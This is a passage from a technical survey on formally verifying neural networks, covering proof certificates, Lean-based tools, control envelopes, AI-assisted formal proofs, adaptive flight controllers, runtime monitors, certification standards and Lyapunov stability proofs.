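The question is whether y can be as large as 4. Marabou splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the second ReLU is active. If it is inactive, b is at most 0. Then −2b, a and y − 4 would all have to be zero or more, and so would their sum:

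−2b + a + (y − 4) ≥ 0

But y equals 2b − a, so the left side is −4, a contradiction that rules out this case. If the ReLU is active, b is at most 1, and replacing −2b with 2(1 − b) gives −2, which is also a contradiction. Marabou has to find the multipliers, here 2, 1 and 1, while the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the result is negative.

The mathematical basis is the Farkas lemma, which guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues wrote their checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved in Imandra that a contradiction of this kind rules out a solution, that the two cases of a split cover every possibility, and that each of Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds on a ReLU is valid. They left the proof of the whole checker's soundness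 for future work.

On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, the new checker took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for an unverified checker in C++. Exact arithmetic accounts for some of this roughly 2,000-fold slowdown, but the checker's developers attribute much of it to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so the slowdown may shrink.

### Networks in Lean

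A proof about a network also may not apply to the program that runs it. Exporting a network from one tool to another can change how it handles its inputs, and the proof may assume exact arithmetic when the computer rounds. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) address this by giving each network a single definition in Lean, which they use to run it, train it and prove things about it. They also prove that their method of computing gradients is correct for the operations it supports.

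They tried the system on 30 questions about networks that recognise handwritten digits:

| Method | Questions proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on each number, in Lean | 0 | 6 s |
| Linear bounds, in Lean | 6 | 23 s |
| Linear bounds with adjusted slopes, in Lean | 6 | 14 s |
| Outside solver, on a CPU | 13 | 8 s |
| Outside solver, on a GPU | 13 | 8 s |

The outside solver's extra results count as proved in Lean only after Lean rechecks the solver's bounds. Even the Lean results in this test rest on an assumption, because the bounds use the computer's floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about.

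George and colleagues avoid this assumption elsewhere by defining floating-point arithmetic in Lean bit by bit, but this is extremely slow. In one test, a single round of refining a controller against possible counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in Lean, about 80,000 times as long. Checking can be fast when the network is simple. For a digit classifier with a single linear layer, Lean took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image to check whether small pixel changes could alter the answer, and it confirmed that they could not for 318 of 360 images.

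TorchLean also defines layers with memory, such as those in Mamba. With these definitions, one can precisely state a claim about every step of such a layer, but proving it still requires an invariant.

### An invariant from physics

When a network controls a physical system, people may be able to find an invariant without understanding the network's weights. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a logic for programs that control moving objects. A person first writes a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each situation, and then uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any controller that follows the rule is safe for unlimited time.

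One example is a car following another that moves at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking, and allows other actions only if they leave enough room to brake later. The invariant is essentially that the gap is longer than the distance the car needs to stop closing in. A car that closes at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres.

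The trained network is involved only in the last step, when a network verifier checks that it chooses an action the envelope allows in every state that satisfies the invariant. If the check succeeds, it proves that the network is safe for ever, even though it considers only a single pass through the network.

The braking distance formula contains a squared term, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each nonlinear condition between piecewise linear bounds, which makes some safe states look unsafe. They then check each apparent failure against the exact condition. The network is a single linear function in the region around each apparent failure, so this check involves only the network's few inputs, not every hidden unit.

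Teuber and colleagues' largest test used networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, or 270 in total. They checked eight cases, one for each previous instruction to the pilot. They proved two cases safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours, because the tool listed every region of failure, up to 49,428 in a single case. In one failure, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

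These proofs assume that the other aircraft flies level. Without that assumption, Teuber and colleagues found failures even in the two safe cases. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same prover to networks that drive cars.

All the networks in the 2024 paper are feedforward. For a recurrent controller, a verifier could treat the hidden state as an extra input with any possible value, which for tanh units means any value between −1 and 1. If the network chose an allowed action for every combination of these values, it would be safe whatever its hidden state. But most of these combinations may never occur, and some of them could produce a forbidden action. The proof would then also need an invariant for the hidden state, which brings back the problem of u, v and w.

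A monitor can avoid the problem by enforcing the envelope while the system runs. Whenever the network chooses a forbidden action, the monitor replaces it with a safe one, such as braking. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also covers recurrent and adaptive networks, but it requires an envelope that has been proved safe and a safe action that is always available.

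### Proofs written by AI

In 2026 AI agents made very long formal proofs much easier to produce. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic's model Claude turned a 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving about 30,300 theorems along the way. People had expected the job to take years. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the company Axiom Math used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of code.

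The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human original (Computational Complexity, 2026). The Stacks Project needed about 2,100 lines of Lean per page, while the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed about 100,000 per page. This is probably partly because the Fermat proof relies on a large body of earlier work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that people had formalised only a tiny fraction of mathematics beforehand.

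Interactive proofs about large systems used to take months or years of human work, but that is no longer a good reason to avoid many of them. AI could also help to find invariants. An agent could propose u − v ≤ 1, see that it can fail one step after the state with u = 101 and v = 100, and add a limit on v. Bad guesses waste time but can't lead to a false theorem, because the proof assistant rejects them. Similarly, a proof checker makes it safer to use a verifier written by AI, such as Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition.

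Proof checkers can have bugs. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, in the summer of 2026. Checking important proofs with a second, independent kernel reduces this risk.

Better provers cannot make an undecidable problem decidable. For any sound checker, some safe recurrent networks have no certificate that the checker could confirm, so no AI can write one.

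Other networks may have proofs that are too long to be useful. A claim about a trained network includes all its weights, whereas the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. With one line for each weight, a proof about the 2.8-billion-weight version of Mamba would be about 215 times as long as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The usual solution is to prove a checking program correct once and then run it on the weights. Most of the effort then goes into computation, which an AI that writes proofs can reduce only by finding a better method of checking.

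A proof that a ReLU network is safe can also be too long because it may have to cover exponentially many activation patterns. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check quickly, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have one too. Most complexity theorists believe some of those answers have no such proof. If they are right, some safe feedforward networks have no short proof in any formal system, although training may rarely produce such networks.

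AI provers also need a precise statement to prove, and nobody has defined in terms of pixels what it means for a picture to contain a pedestrian. Researchers instead prove other properties, such as that small changes to the pixels don't change the label, but a network can have that property and still mislabel pedestrians. The aircraft networks are easier to specify because a near-collision is defined by distances in feet.

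## What changes when a network keeps learning in use?

An adaptive network keeps changing its weights after a proof about them is finished, so for the proof to stay valid, it must treat the weights as part of the state.

### Weights as part of the state

Suppose ten numbers, such as speed, height and pitch angle, describe an aircraft's motion, and a feedforward network with 1,000 adjustable weights controls it. The state has 10 dimensions if the weights are fixed, but 1,010 if the network learns in flight, because the weights then become part of the state. Many learning rules also keep a running average for every weight, which would bring the total to 2,010.

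A proof about the network's current weights covers only a ten-dimensional slice of the learning system's 1,010-dimensional state space. The next update changes the weights, and the proof no longer applies. Even a very coarse grid, with ten values for each number, has 10^10 cells for the fixed network and 10^1,010 for the learning one.

The incoming data determine where the weights go. In 2005 Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, noted that nearly all learning algorithms used in flight control have the same basic form. They take the old parameters and add a correction, which depends on the latest error and on a constant called the learning gain. A simple version for one weight is

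w(t+1) = w(t) + K × error × u(t)

K is the gain and u is the input, such as the rudder angle. The weight w is the network's estimate of how strongly the aircraft responds to the rudder. If the true value is θ, the aircraft's response is θu, the network predicts wu, and the error is (θ − w)u. Each update therefore multiplies the gap between θ and w by 1 − Ku².

With K = 0.5 and u = 1, the gap halves at every step. With the same gain and u = 3, each step multiplies the gap by −3.5, so the weight overshoots further every time. With u = 0, the weight doesn't change, because the rudder's effect can't be measured while it stays still. The learning rule is the same in all three cases. A verifier would have to consider every sequence of data the aircraft might encounter, including data produced partly by the network's own actions.

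### Safe now, safe later, and settled

People who ask whether a learning network is safe may be asking about the function it computes now or about every function it may learn. They may also want to know whether its learning stabilizes. These three questions can have different answers.

The one-number recurrent network from earlier illustrates this, with its weight now adjustable:

h(t+1) = ReLU(a(t) h(t) + x(t))

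Suppose that h must never exceed 5, with inputs between 0 and 1 as before. The current function, with a at 0.5, is safe because it keeps h at or below 2. If learning moves a to 0.9 and stops there, it has settled on an unsafe function. If a instead keeps changing forever but stays between 0 and 0.8, h still never exceeds 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5.

That last calculation gives an inductive invariant for the combined state, in which a lies between 0 and 0.8 and h lies between 0 and 5. The invariant holds for any learning rule, as long as the software keeps a within its limits. Its upper bound on h is looser than the bound of 2 that holds when a stays at 0.5.

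A network that is safe under each setting of its weights can become unsafe when learning switches between them, so checking each setting separately is not enough. Consider a network with two hidden numbers, u and v, and two settings. Under setting A, the new u is 2v and the new v is 0. Under setting B, the new u is 0 and the new v is 2u. If either setting stays fixed, both numbers are 0 after two steps, whatever they were at the start. But if learning alternates between A and B, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, and the nonzero number doubles at every step. A proof needs one invariant that every setting preserves, such as the range from 0 to 5 in the one-number example.

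### NASA's learning flight controller

The argument that standard verification fails for such networks developed from work on NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which was meant to keep an aircraft flyable after damage or the failure of a control surface. The test aircraft was an F-15 fighter with canards, extra movable surfaces in front of the wings that could disturb the airflow to imitate a damaged wing.

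In the version that Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe, the controller turned the pilot's commands and the sensor readings into desired rates of roll, pitch and yaw. It then used a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface movements should produce those rates. When damage made the model wrong, the aircraft's motion differed from the desired motion. A neural network learned during flight to produce a correction signal that reduced this difference.

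Another version used a network that added units as it learned, so its state space gained dimensions during the flight. Even the figure of 1,010 therefore understates the problem.

*Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (Mili, Jiang and colleagues, 2004) argued that traditional testing and proving cannot certify online learners because both rely on assumptions that these systems violate. *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods* (Sheldon and Mili, 2004) spelled out those assumptions. Testing assumes that the test conditions are at least as demanding as real use. Proving assumes that the program will run under the conditions the proof takes for granted. Both assumptions are hard to justify for a learning network because its function changes during use. The function that was tested is therefore different from the one that runs later, and nobody can work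 out the later function from the program code alone.

Sheldon and Mili did not conclude that older methods were useless. They proposed to write every verification result in a common form:

P(S ⊒ R | A) = p

In words, the system S meets the specification R with probability p if assumption A holds. A mathematical proof would give p = 1, and a series of tests would usually give a lower p.

They also ranked specifications by strength. The strongest is the exact function that the program computes, and a safety property is much weaker.

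When a network keeps learning in use, the first update invalidates any proof about the exact function it computes, but a proof of a weaker safety property can survive, just as the limit of 5 on h still holds while a changes.

The common form also lets people combine results. If one method shows that a system meets one specification with probability 0.99, and another shows that it meets a second with probability 0.98, the system meets both with probability 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. Sheldon and Mili state that this formula requires the two events to be independent. Independence is doubtful for a damaged aircraft, because one unusual situation could make the system violate both specifications. The combined result also still depends on assumption A, so combining results doesn't help if A fails in flight.

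The framework never produced a general safety proof for the F-15 system. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (2006), Liu, Cukic and colleagues report that their group's earlier formal work on certain families of networks suggested that changes in the learning data strongly affect behaviour. They turned to continual monitoring because nobody can list every condition an aircraft may meet.

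Jacklin and colleagues note that adaptive software is deterministic, so the same inputs and starting values always produce the same behavior. In their view, the hard part is proving that learning converges repeatably and fast enough, without becoming unstable. Starting from the same values every time would help with repeatability, but they consider this infeasible because a controller may have to restart in mid-flight. Their view fits the mathematics better than the claim that proof is impossible, because the difficulty comes from the size of the combined state space and the variety of the data.

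### Running a model checker on the learning code

Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, tried a model checker on code from one version of the flight system. The checker had to store every state, and it ran out of memory during the first pass through the simulation loop, while the neural networks were running their learning iterations. With the networks removed, it completed several passes before running out.

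The researchers had more success checking a single component. In 487 simulated flights of ten seconds each, with varied controller settings, slightly more than half ended with "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. The failures disappeared when the researchers removed the networks. They recorded the inputs that led to one failure in the network controlling roll, then gave the model checker only those inputs and that network's code. The model checker traced the error to an exponential function whose input had no size limit, and adding a limit removed the failures.

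The engineers found this serious bug without knowing the system's original requirements. But they checked only one component, using inputs that a simulation had already shown to be bad. The result doesn't establish that the repaired network is safe on other inputs or after further learning.

Model checking works better on the supervisory program around a learning controller than on the learning itself. The program decides when to switch the controller on and which tasks run when. According to Jacklin and colleagues, it usually has finitely many discrete states, whereas learning involves continuous quantities. Researchers have rounded such quantities to a few values so that a model checker can search them, but the search may miss important states if the rounding is too coarse.

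### Freezing and limiting the network

The simplest remedy is to stop the network's learning before certification. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the example of a network that estimates the fuel in a tank from sensor readings. Engineers trained it on data from a detailed model and then fixed its weights. They also showed mathematically that its output stayed well behaved between the test points, so it would not suddenly report a false fuel level.

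For frozen networks, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend checking the training data, testing on separate data and covering the whole range of possible inputs. They say developers should also show that the updating mechanism is disabled, so that the network can't start learning again by accident.

A frozen controller can still change its behaviour in a planned way. In gain scheduling, engineers prepare a set of controller settings for each of many flight conditions, and the computer selects a set using measurements such as airspeed and altitude. Engineers can test each set as an ordinary fixed controller. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, called gain scheduling the most common adaptive technique in flight control. It does not cover arbitrary damage, because an aileron can break in infinitely many ways and engineers cannot prepare settings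 for all of them.

Another option is to verify the network again after each change. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, note that existing methods assume fixed networks and argue for verification that runs while the network is in use. A safety margin can reduce how often a new proof is needed. Suppose a proof shows that a feedforward network's output never exceeds 4, and the limit is 5. If no update can change any output by more than 0.01, the limit holds for the next 100 updates without a new proof. This calculation fails for a network with memory, because the effect of a small weight change can build up over many steps.

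Engineers can also let the network keep learning but limit its output. If the network may adjust a control surface by at most 2 degrees, and the ordinary controller can handle any disturbance of up to 2 degrees, the aircraft is safe whatever the weights are. Engineers can then treat the network as an arbitrary disturbance of up to 2 degrees and leave its 1,000 weights out of the proof.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a network that estimates a single quantity. Engineers choose a safe range, and if the estimate falls outside it, the system switches to a fixed value in the middle of the range. The switch needs its own analysis, because a sudden jump from the edge to the middle could disturb the aircraft.

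Limits like these work best when the network only improves efficiency. After severe damage, a correction of 2 degrees may be far too small to keep the aircraft flying. Thompson and colleagues criticize mathematical bounds on adaptive controllers for the same reason. These bounds usually depend on restricting adaptation or on an unrealistically simple model of the aircraft.

### Monitors in flight

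Monitors watch a learning network during operation, so engineers don't have to predict everything it might do. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, 2004) proposed several for the F-15 system. One, a novelty detector, looks for data unlike anything in normal flight. It applies a mathematical transformation to the normal data, encloses the result in the smallest possible sphere, and flags any point that falls outside. The transformation lets the boundary follow the shape of the original data.

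The boundary came from 800 data points recorded during 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. The detector was then tested on two simulated failures. In one, part of the tail jammed at 3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty score rose after both, and rose more for the broken aileron. Two simulated failures are too few to estimate how often the detector would miss real damage or raise a false alarm.

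The detector also has to be fast enough to keep up with the aircraft. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) split the data into parts and combined the results, which reduced the computation needed to build the boundary from n³ to about n^(3/2) log n for n data points.

A novelty detector that blocks all unfamiliar data also prevents the network from learning to fly a damaged aircraft, because the network needs the unfamiliar data that the damage produces. The 2006 monitoring study therefore uses the size and duration of a disturbance to separate brief glitches, which the detector blocks, from lasting failures. However, a failure can be identified as lasting only after it has continued for a while.

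A second monitor tracks the learning process itself. It calculates a Lyapunov function, whose value should fall as the network settles, and warns if the value rises. This suits a network that learns from each data point as it arrives. For a network that collects data and learns from it in batches, the 2006 study found this monitor ineffective and instead attached a reliability measure to each output.

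NASA's Confidence Tool also checks outputs, by estimating a range of uncertainty around the network's correction signal. Gupta and colleagues simulated a canard failure and found that the range, narrow at first, widened sharply after the failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. But a narrow range doesn't guarantee a good correction. Jacklin and colleagues warn that the tool can't distinguish the best solution from a local one, where every small change to the weights increases the error but a large change would reduce it.

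### Switching to a simple controller

A warning is useful only if the system has a safe way to respond. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. In it, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple verified controller takes over before the system reaches an unrecoverable state. As with a monitor that enforces a control envelope, engineers don't have to verify the complex controller.

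The proof must account for the timing of the switch. The car in the earlier example closes on another at 10 metres per second and, braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop closing in. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the learning controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check. Between checks, the car would gain 1.01 metres on the other and reach a closing speed of 10.2 metres per second, which takes another 10.4 metres to remove. The monitor must therefore switch to braking if the gap is less than about 11.4 metres.

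Monitors can also help improve a controller between runs. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses monitors to repair learned controllers together with the certificates meant to prove those controllers safe.

The proof that a fallback controller is safe usually assumes an undamaged vehicle. A simple controller that can always recover an intact F-15 may be unable to fly one with half an aileron missing. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that when a learning algorithm directly reconfigures the controls, there may be no safe limits to set and no backup to return to. The case for using the system may then rest entirely on mathematical analysis done before it enters service. The safeguards are therefore weakest in the emergencies that NASA wanted a learning controller to handle.

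### Certification rules

In the United States, developers usually get aircraft software approved by following DO-178, an industry standard that the FAA accepts and that covers requirements, design and testing. Jacklin reported in 2008 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system. Of the 25 topics he reviewed in DO-178B, the version then in force, he judged that adaptive software made only six harder. These included defining the software's requirements and performance, planning its verification and choosing test cases.

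Requirements are a problem because engineers would have to state how well an aircraft should fly after damage they can't describe in advance. Some developers argued that ordinary methods could satisfy every item in the standard. Jacklin replied that the standard has no measure of whether a plan is good enough. The FAA and its representatives decide that, and they had no earlier approvals to guide them.

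Wilkinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about DO-178C, the next version. The rules assume that people can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before a system enters service. The team found it extremely difficult to decide which rules apply to adaptive systems in general, but considered it possible for a particular system. They worked through the standard's objectives for one example controller and recommended starting with the safety of the whole aircraft system instead of the software alone. Their report informed the FAA but did not set its policy.

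Researchers are still working on how to certify controllers that learn. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) address controllers that learn in flight on large aircraft in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues propose tests for programs that update their models throughout their execution in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*.

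Regulators have mostly begun with frozen networks. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which need a different kind of assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models frozen at approval and excludes learning in operation. G-34/WG-114, the joint standards group of SAE and EUROCAE, also planned the first version of its standard for models trained before use. Under this approach, a manufacturer can still collect data in flight and retrain a network on the ground, but must verify the new version before it flies.

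## How does a Lyapunov function prove stability without exploring states?

A Lyapunov function assigns zero to a chosen target state of a system and a positive number to every other state. If this number decreases to zero along every trajectory, then every trajectory approaches the target. The proof is an inequality that holds for all states at once, so it doesn't require listing the states or calculating where each one leads. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his 1892 doctoral dissertation.

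### The theorem

Measuring the state relative to the target puts the target at zero. A system is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory approaches zero and if, for any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to zero stay within that distance of it. The second condition excludes systems in which a tiny push sends the state far away before it returns.

For systems that move in steps, Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses a version of the theorem with a short proof. Suppose V is a continuous Lyapunov function that falls at every step by at least the squared distance from zero:

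V(next state) − V(state) ≤ −|state|²

V falls at each step by at least the square of the state's distance from zero, and V can't go below zero, so the squared distances over the whole run add up to at most V's starting value. If V starts at 5, the state can be 0.1 or more from zero at no more than 500 steps, because 500 × 0.1² = 5. A similar limit holds for every distance, however small, so the state approaches zero. A state that starts close to zero also stays close, because its V starts small and never rises, and the squared distance can't exceed V without the next step taking V below zero.

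Many physical systems change continuously and obey an equation x' = f(x), where x' is the rate of change of x. The inequality then concerns V', the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) states the standard result that the system is globally asymptotically stable if V' is negative everywhere except at zero and V grows without limit far from zero.

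To see why, suppose V levelled off at some value c above zero. The state would then stay forever in the region where V lies between c and its starting value. That region is bounded and excludes zero, so V falls there at some minimum rate and would drop below c in finite time, a contradiction. The region is bounded only because V grows without limit as the state moves away from zero. Otherwise the state might go to infinity while V fell.

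### Weight 0.5 and weight 2

A recurrent network with one hidden unit and no input might follow the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(0.5 h(t))

The Lyapunov function here is V = h². Since tanh z is never further from zero than z, each step at least halves |h| and so reduces V at least fourfold. After five steps, h is within 1/32 (about 0.031) of zero from any start between −1 and 1. A run from h = 1 reaches 0.028, slightly below that bound.

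The same argument works for a network of any size that follows h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t)), provided that W shortens every vector, with V as the sum of the squares of the hidden numbers. For the 128-unit network with 2^2048 states, the proof requires only the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, which a computer can estimate almost instantly.

With a weight of 2 instead of 0.5, the unit settles near 0.96 if it starts above zero and near −0.96 if it starts below. No Lyapunov function can prove that the unit always approaches zero, because a unit at the resting point near 0.96 stays there, so V cannot fall. A different function, the squared distance from that resting point, proves that the unit approaches it from any positive start, because this distance falls at every step.

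### Level sets as invariants

No step raises V, so the states in which V is at most some constant c form an inductive invariant. If c can be chosen so that this set contains every starting state and no bad ones, the stability proof also proves safety.

In the two-number network that switches between settings A and B, setting A makes the new u equal to 2v and the new v equal to 0. Under A, V = u² + 5v² is a Lyapunov function, because its next value is 4v², which is lower by u² + v². On the run from (0, 1) to (2, 0) to (0, 0), V goes from 5 to 4 to 0. Squared distance from zero is not a Lyapunov function here, because the first step of that run doubles the distance.

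The set where V ≤ 5 is an ellipse in which u never exceeds √5, or about 2.24, so u never exceeds that value on a run from (0, 1). The true maximum is 2. If the safety limit were 2.1, this V could not prove that the run is safe, because its bound is above the limit, but u² + 4.1v² could, with a bound of about 2.03.

Setting B has its own Lyapunov function, 5u² + v², but neither function works for both settings. For example, when B moves the state from (2, 0) to (0, 4), u² + 5v² rises from 4 to 80. No other function could work for both, because alternating between the settings makes the state grow without limit. To cover a network that learns, V must either decrease under every setting of the weights that learning can reach or depend on the weights as well as the state.

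### Deriving a learning rule from its proof

In adaptive control, engineers first choose the Lyapunov function V and then derive a learning rule that makes V decrease. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reviews the field's roughly seventy-year history.

Suppose the plant, as control engineers call the system under control, obeys

x' = ax + u

where u is the controller's action and a is an unknown constant. The plant should behave like a reference model, m' = −2m + 2r, which moves smoothly towards a command r. The controller uses u = −kx + 2r. If k equalled a + 2, the plant would follow the same equation as the model, but nobody knows a, so k has to adapt. Let e = x − m be the tracking error. Subtracting the two equations gives

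e' = −2e − (k − a − 2)x

A natural V combines the tracking error with the error in k:

V = e²/2 + (k − a − 2)²/(2g)

Here g is a positive constant, the learning gain. The rate of change is

V' = −2e² − (k − a − 2)xe + (k − a − 2)k'/g

The middle term could be positive, and its size depends on the unknown a. But the designer is free to choose k'. The rule

k' = gxe

makes the last two terms cancel, which leaves V' = −2e². V contains a, but the learning rule doesn't, so the controller can follow it without knowing a.

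Suppose a is 3, so that without control x would grow about twentyfold every second. Let x, m and k start at 0, with g = 1. V starts at 12.5 and never rises, so for any command the tracking error e never exceeds 5 and k stays between 0 and 10. The integral of the squared error over all time is at most 6.25. If the command is bounded, e also approaches zero. A bounded command limits how fast e can change, so if e kept returning to some fixed nonzero size, the integral would be infinite.

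The proof does not show that k reaches its ideal value of 5, because V' is zero whenever e is zero, whatever k is. If x and the command are both zero, for example, the learning rule leaves k at 0 forever.

A system generally needs persistent excitation to learn the correct parameters, meaning that the data in every time window of some fixed length vary enough to determine every parameter. Suppose a network predicts w₁u + w₂ and is trained only on u = 1. The data then determine only the sum of the weights. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 0) both predict 3, but at u = 2 they predict 4 and 6. A network whose output depends linearly on 1,000 weights needs data that vary in 1,000 independent directions, which an aircraft in steady cruise is unlikely to provide. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that deliberately creating this variation can conflict with keeping the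 system steady, and that many adaptive controllers track well without it.

### When the model is slightly wrong

An adaptive flight controller has to cancel an unknown function, not just ax, so engineers replace the single gain k with a neural network. Even with the best possible weights, the network only approximates the function. If the remaining error is at most 0.1, the same derivation gives

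V' ≤ −2e² + 0.1|e|

This is guaranteed to be negative only when |e| exceeds 0.05. When |e| is smaller, V can rise by up to 0.00125 per second. The rise is slow, but the proof does not bound its total, so the weights may drift without limit while the tracking error stays small.

The limit of 0.1 is conditional because the theorem behind such approximations applies to a bounded region, as Shin (2005) notes in *Neural Network Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Regimes*. The proof must therefore also show that the state never leaves that region, for example by finding a level set of V that fits inside it.

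One remedy for drift is a leak, which pulls the weights towards zero. In the single-gain example, with a disturbance of up to 0.1, the rule could become k' = xe − 0.01k. V then falls whenever |e| is above about 0.28 or k is more than about 5 away from its ideal value. From any starting point, the state eventually enters a bounded region and stays there, which is called ultimate boundedness.

A proof based on V can confine the state only to a level set, which can be large. The smallest suitable one here allows errors of up to about 5. The leak also causes an error. With a command of 0 and no disturbance, x settles near 0.17 or −0.17 instead of 0, because the leak pulls k down to 3, where control only just cancels the plant's growth. Only a lasting error stops k from falling further.

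Another remedy is projection, which stops any update that would take a weight outside a fixed range. If the ideal weights lie within that range, projection never makes V rise faster. But engineers must know a suitable range in advance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* warns that leaks and projection keep the weights bounded but can leave errors whose size depends on unknown quantities.

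Shin compared leaks and projection in simulations of wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation of an aircraft. Shin's designs also prevent the network from correcting for the physical limits of the control surfaces. A surface at its limit can't respond, and a network that treated the resulting error as a fault in its model would learn an incorrect correction.

### Rohrs's counterexample

A small error in the model can also make the whole system unstable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed this for the adaptive controllers of the time in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They considered fast dynamics left out of the model and disturbances in the plant's measured output.

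A constant sensor error can make k grow without limit. Suppose the plant with a = 3 has a command of 0, but its sensor reads 0.1 too high. The learning rule uses the reading for both x and e, so k' is g times the reading squared, which is never negative. The sensor error keeps the reading from settling at zero, so k keeps rising. With g = 1, k reaches roughly 10 after 1,000 seconds and 70 after a million.

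In Rohrs and colleagues' best-known example, the Lyapunov proof assumes a plant that obeys y' = −y + 2u, which is stable under any positive feedback gain. The proof is valid for that plant but doesn't cover the actual one, which has an additional response that dies out within a fraction of a second. Because of this response, a gain above about 17 causes growing oscillations, and the learning rule can raise the gain past that point.

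Projection can prevent this failure in some cases. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps everything bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's example, whatever the command. The proof covers plants with a single modelled state variable. They describe most earlier solutions as qualitative or valid only near a particular state, and many of those relied on persistent excitation.

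### The network in the flight system

In work that led to *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005), Sampath Yerramalla and colleagues constructed a Lyapunov function for the kind of learning network used in NASA's F-15 system, which adds units as it learns. They proved that its learning is globally asymptotically stable when the input manifold is fixed, meaning that the set of data it learns from keeps the same shape. *Stability properties of neural networks* (Fuller, Yerramalla and Cukic, 2006) explains that such a proof covers every state for which the Lyapunov function is defined, so it does not depend on which states a test visits.

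Requiring fixed data is a serious restriction, because damage to the aircraft changes the data. In the one-weight learner that estimates the rudder's effect θ, with a gain of 0.5 and a rudder input of 1, the gap between θ and the weight w halves at every step, so V = (θ − w)² falls to a quarter of its value. If damage suddenly changes θ from 2 to 1, V jumps from nearly 0 to 1. If θ then stays at 1, the proof applies again and the gap is below 0.01 after seven steps. But if θ keeps moving by 0.1 per step, the gap levels off at 0.2.

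For changing data, Yerramalla monitors stability instead of proving it, and gives a way to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to recover from a disturbance of a given size. The monitor in *Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) tracks several Lyapunov-like functions, which detect different ways learning can go wrong. It combines them into a single degree of belief that learning is stable, using a method for pooling uncertain evidence. In tests on data from an adaptive flight control system, the monitor detected diverging learning.

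### Contraction and memory

A recurrent network that receives new inputs has no single state to settle into. Knight (2008), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, points out that such networks suit complex control problems because they are dynamic, but that this also makes guarantees about their behaviour necessary when they are used in control. One approach is to compare two runs of the network that start in different states and receive the same inputs. The network is a contraction if the two runs draw together at a fixed rate.

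Suppose a single unit follows h(t+1) = tanh(0.5 h(t) + x(t)), and two runs start from different states but receive the same inputs. Applying tanh to two numbers never increases the difference between them, so each step at least halves the gap between the runs. The squared gap is a Lyapunov function for the difference. A larger network contracts if its matrix W shortens every vector by at least some fixed factor. The length may be weighted, such as √(u² + 5v²) for the network under setting A.

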